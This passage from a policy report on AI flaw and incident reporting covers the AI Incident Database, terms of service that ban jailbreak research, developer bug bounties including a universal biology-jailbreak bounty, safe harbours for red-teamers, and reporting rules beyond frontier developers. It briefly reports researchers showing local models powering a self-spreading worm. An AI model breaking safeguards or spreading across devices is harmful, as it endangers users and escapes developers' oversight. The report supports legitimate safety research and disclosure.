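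### How a public database checks submissions

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and public sources. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, described more than 750 incidents in early 2025, each supported by at least one report, such as a news story or a legal complaint. Editors can therefore check more than the submitter's word, so a prankster cannot simply invent an event.

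A published source can still be wrong or incomplete. The database covers "alleged" harm, and its editors often cannot find out which version of a model was involved or how many people the incident affected. Sometimes nobody can, because the logs no longer exist. One classification scheme that the database uses therefore marks a technical cause as "known" or "potential".

The editors have also proposed recording repeated events as "variants" of an existing incident if they involve the same AI system, have the same cause and do similar harm. If 1,000 people received the same offensive translation, the database could keep one main entry and link the other cases to it. Human editors would probably make fewer duplicate entries than the OECD's automated monitor did for the German wiki. The editors' method suits a public catalogue better than an urgent channel, since the flaw in the three agents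 would need a fix before any journalist wrote about it.

### Terms of service and account bans

Researchers have to test a model before they can report a flaw in it, and the test may break the developer's rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of their platforms, often including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit important research into how easily people can break those safeguards.

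A company can stop this research without suing anyone, by closing the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and several of the same colleagues, says that some researchers lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. VentureBeat reports that the paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney as companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

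A shared form could increase this risk, because one report may reveal to three companies at once that the sender has broken their terms. Leaving out the sender's name gives limited protection. If the report includes the exact prompts, each company can search its logs for the account that sent them.

### What developers accept, and on what terms

The main developers accept some reports about model behaviour, but their public programmes leave gaps. The entries for Google and Anthropic come from Longpre and colleagues.

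| Developer | What it accepts | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacked agents, leaks of its proprietary information and some other safety risks | Jailbreaks are out of scope except in private programmes |
| Google | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines | Content violations go to separate channels |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities, including anonymous reports | Its bounty for model safety is by invitation |

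In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private biology programme to $50,000. The jailbreak must defeat the company's safeguards on a set of questions about biological risks. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* said the agreement covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications.

OpenAI has a good reason to keep such a jailbreak secret, since it might help someone make a biological weapon. But the same prompt might work on other companies' models, and an agreement this broad would apparently stop the finder from warning those companies or CERT/CC without OpenAI's permission. An exception for confidential reports to affected developers and an approved coordinator would let the developers fix their models without making the prompt public.

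The research organisation Transluce keeps more control over what it publishes. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, but preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research. The policy treats most problems with model behaviour differently, partly because many have no specific technical fix.

### Safe harbours for outside researchers

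The 2024 paper proposed two protections, which AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* explains. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour protects them from account suspensions and similar measures. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them could still suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

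In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard version that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. In the example, if only A and B adopted it, C could still sue the researcher or close their account. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers in the announcement but does not say which customers had adopted the framework.

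The law fills few of these gaps. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the main federal hacking law over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop notes, but that policy does not bind companies. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills on frontier AI had a safe harbour for security research that uses AI.

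The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals can also call themselves researchers. If someone is trying to extract instructions for a weapon, waiting for a report could be dangerous. A company could require approval before the riskiest tests, but it might approve only researchers it expects to be friendly. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, with ethical oversight. This would suit universities, which usually have ethics boards, but independent researchers would need another body to review their plans.

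### Reporting beyond the largest developers

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting rules for the largest developers miss many of the risks from AI agents. New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power spent training them. Matias and Zhang would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next.

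When anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer may never see what it does. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on these models. They also want cheaper ways to report and strong rules on conflicts of interest, since the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

The case for including these companies is strong, but their reports would add to the regulator's workload, and a small company may not know whether a strange result is an incident. Computing power is also easier to measure than how independently an agent acts. A regulator could start with agents that can make payments, change other people's systems or affect medical care.

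FLARE-AI already accepts reports about any AI system, but delivering them is harder when the model is open. If thousands of companies have downloaded a flawed model, its developer can release a corrected version but may not know who still runs the old one. The report would also have to reach the sites that host the model and the companies that build on it. FLARE-AI's designers worry that smaller developers may lack the resources to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, so many of the companies that build on the model would probably still need to receive reports by ordinary email.
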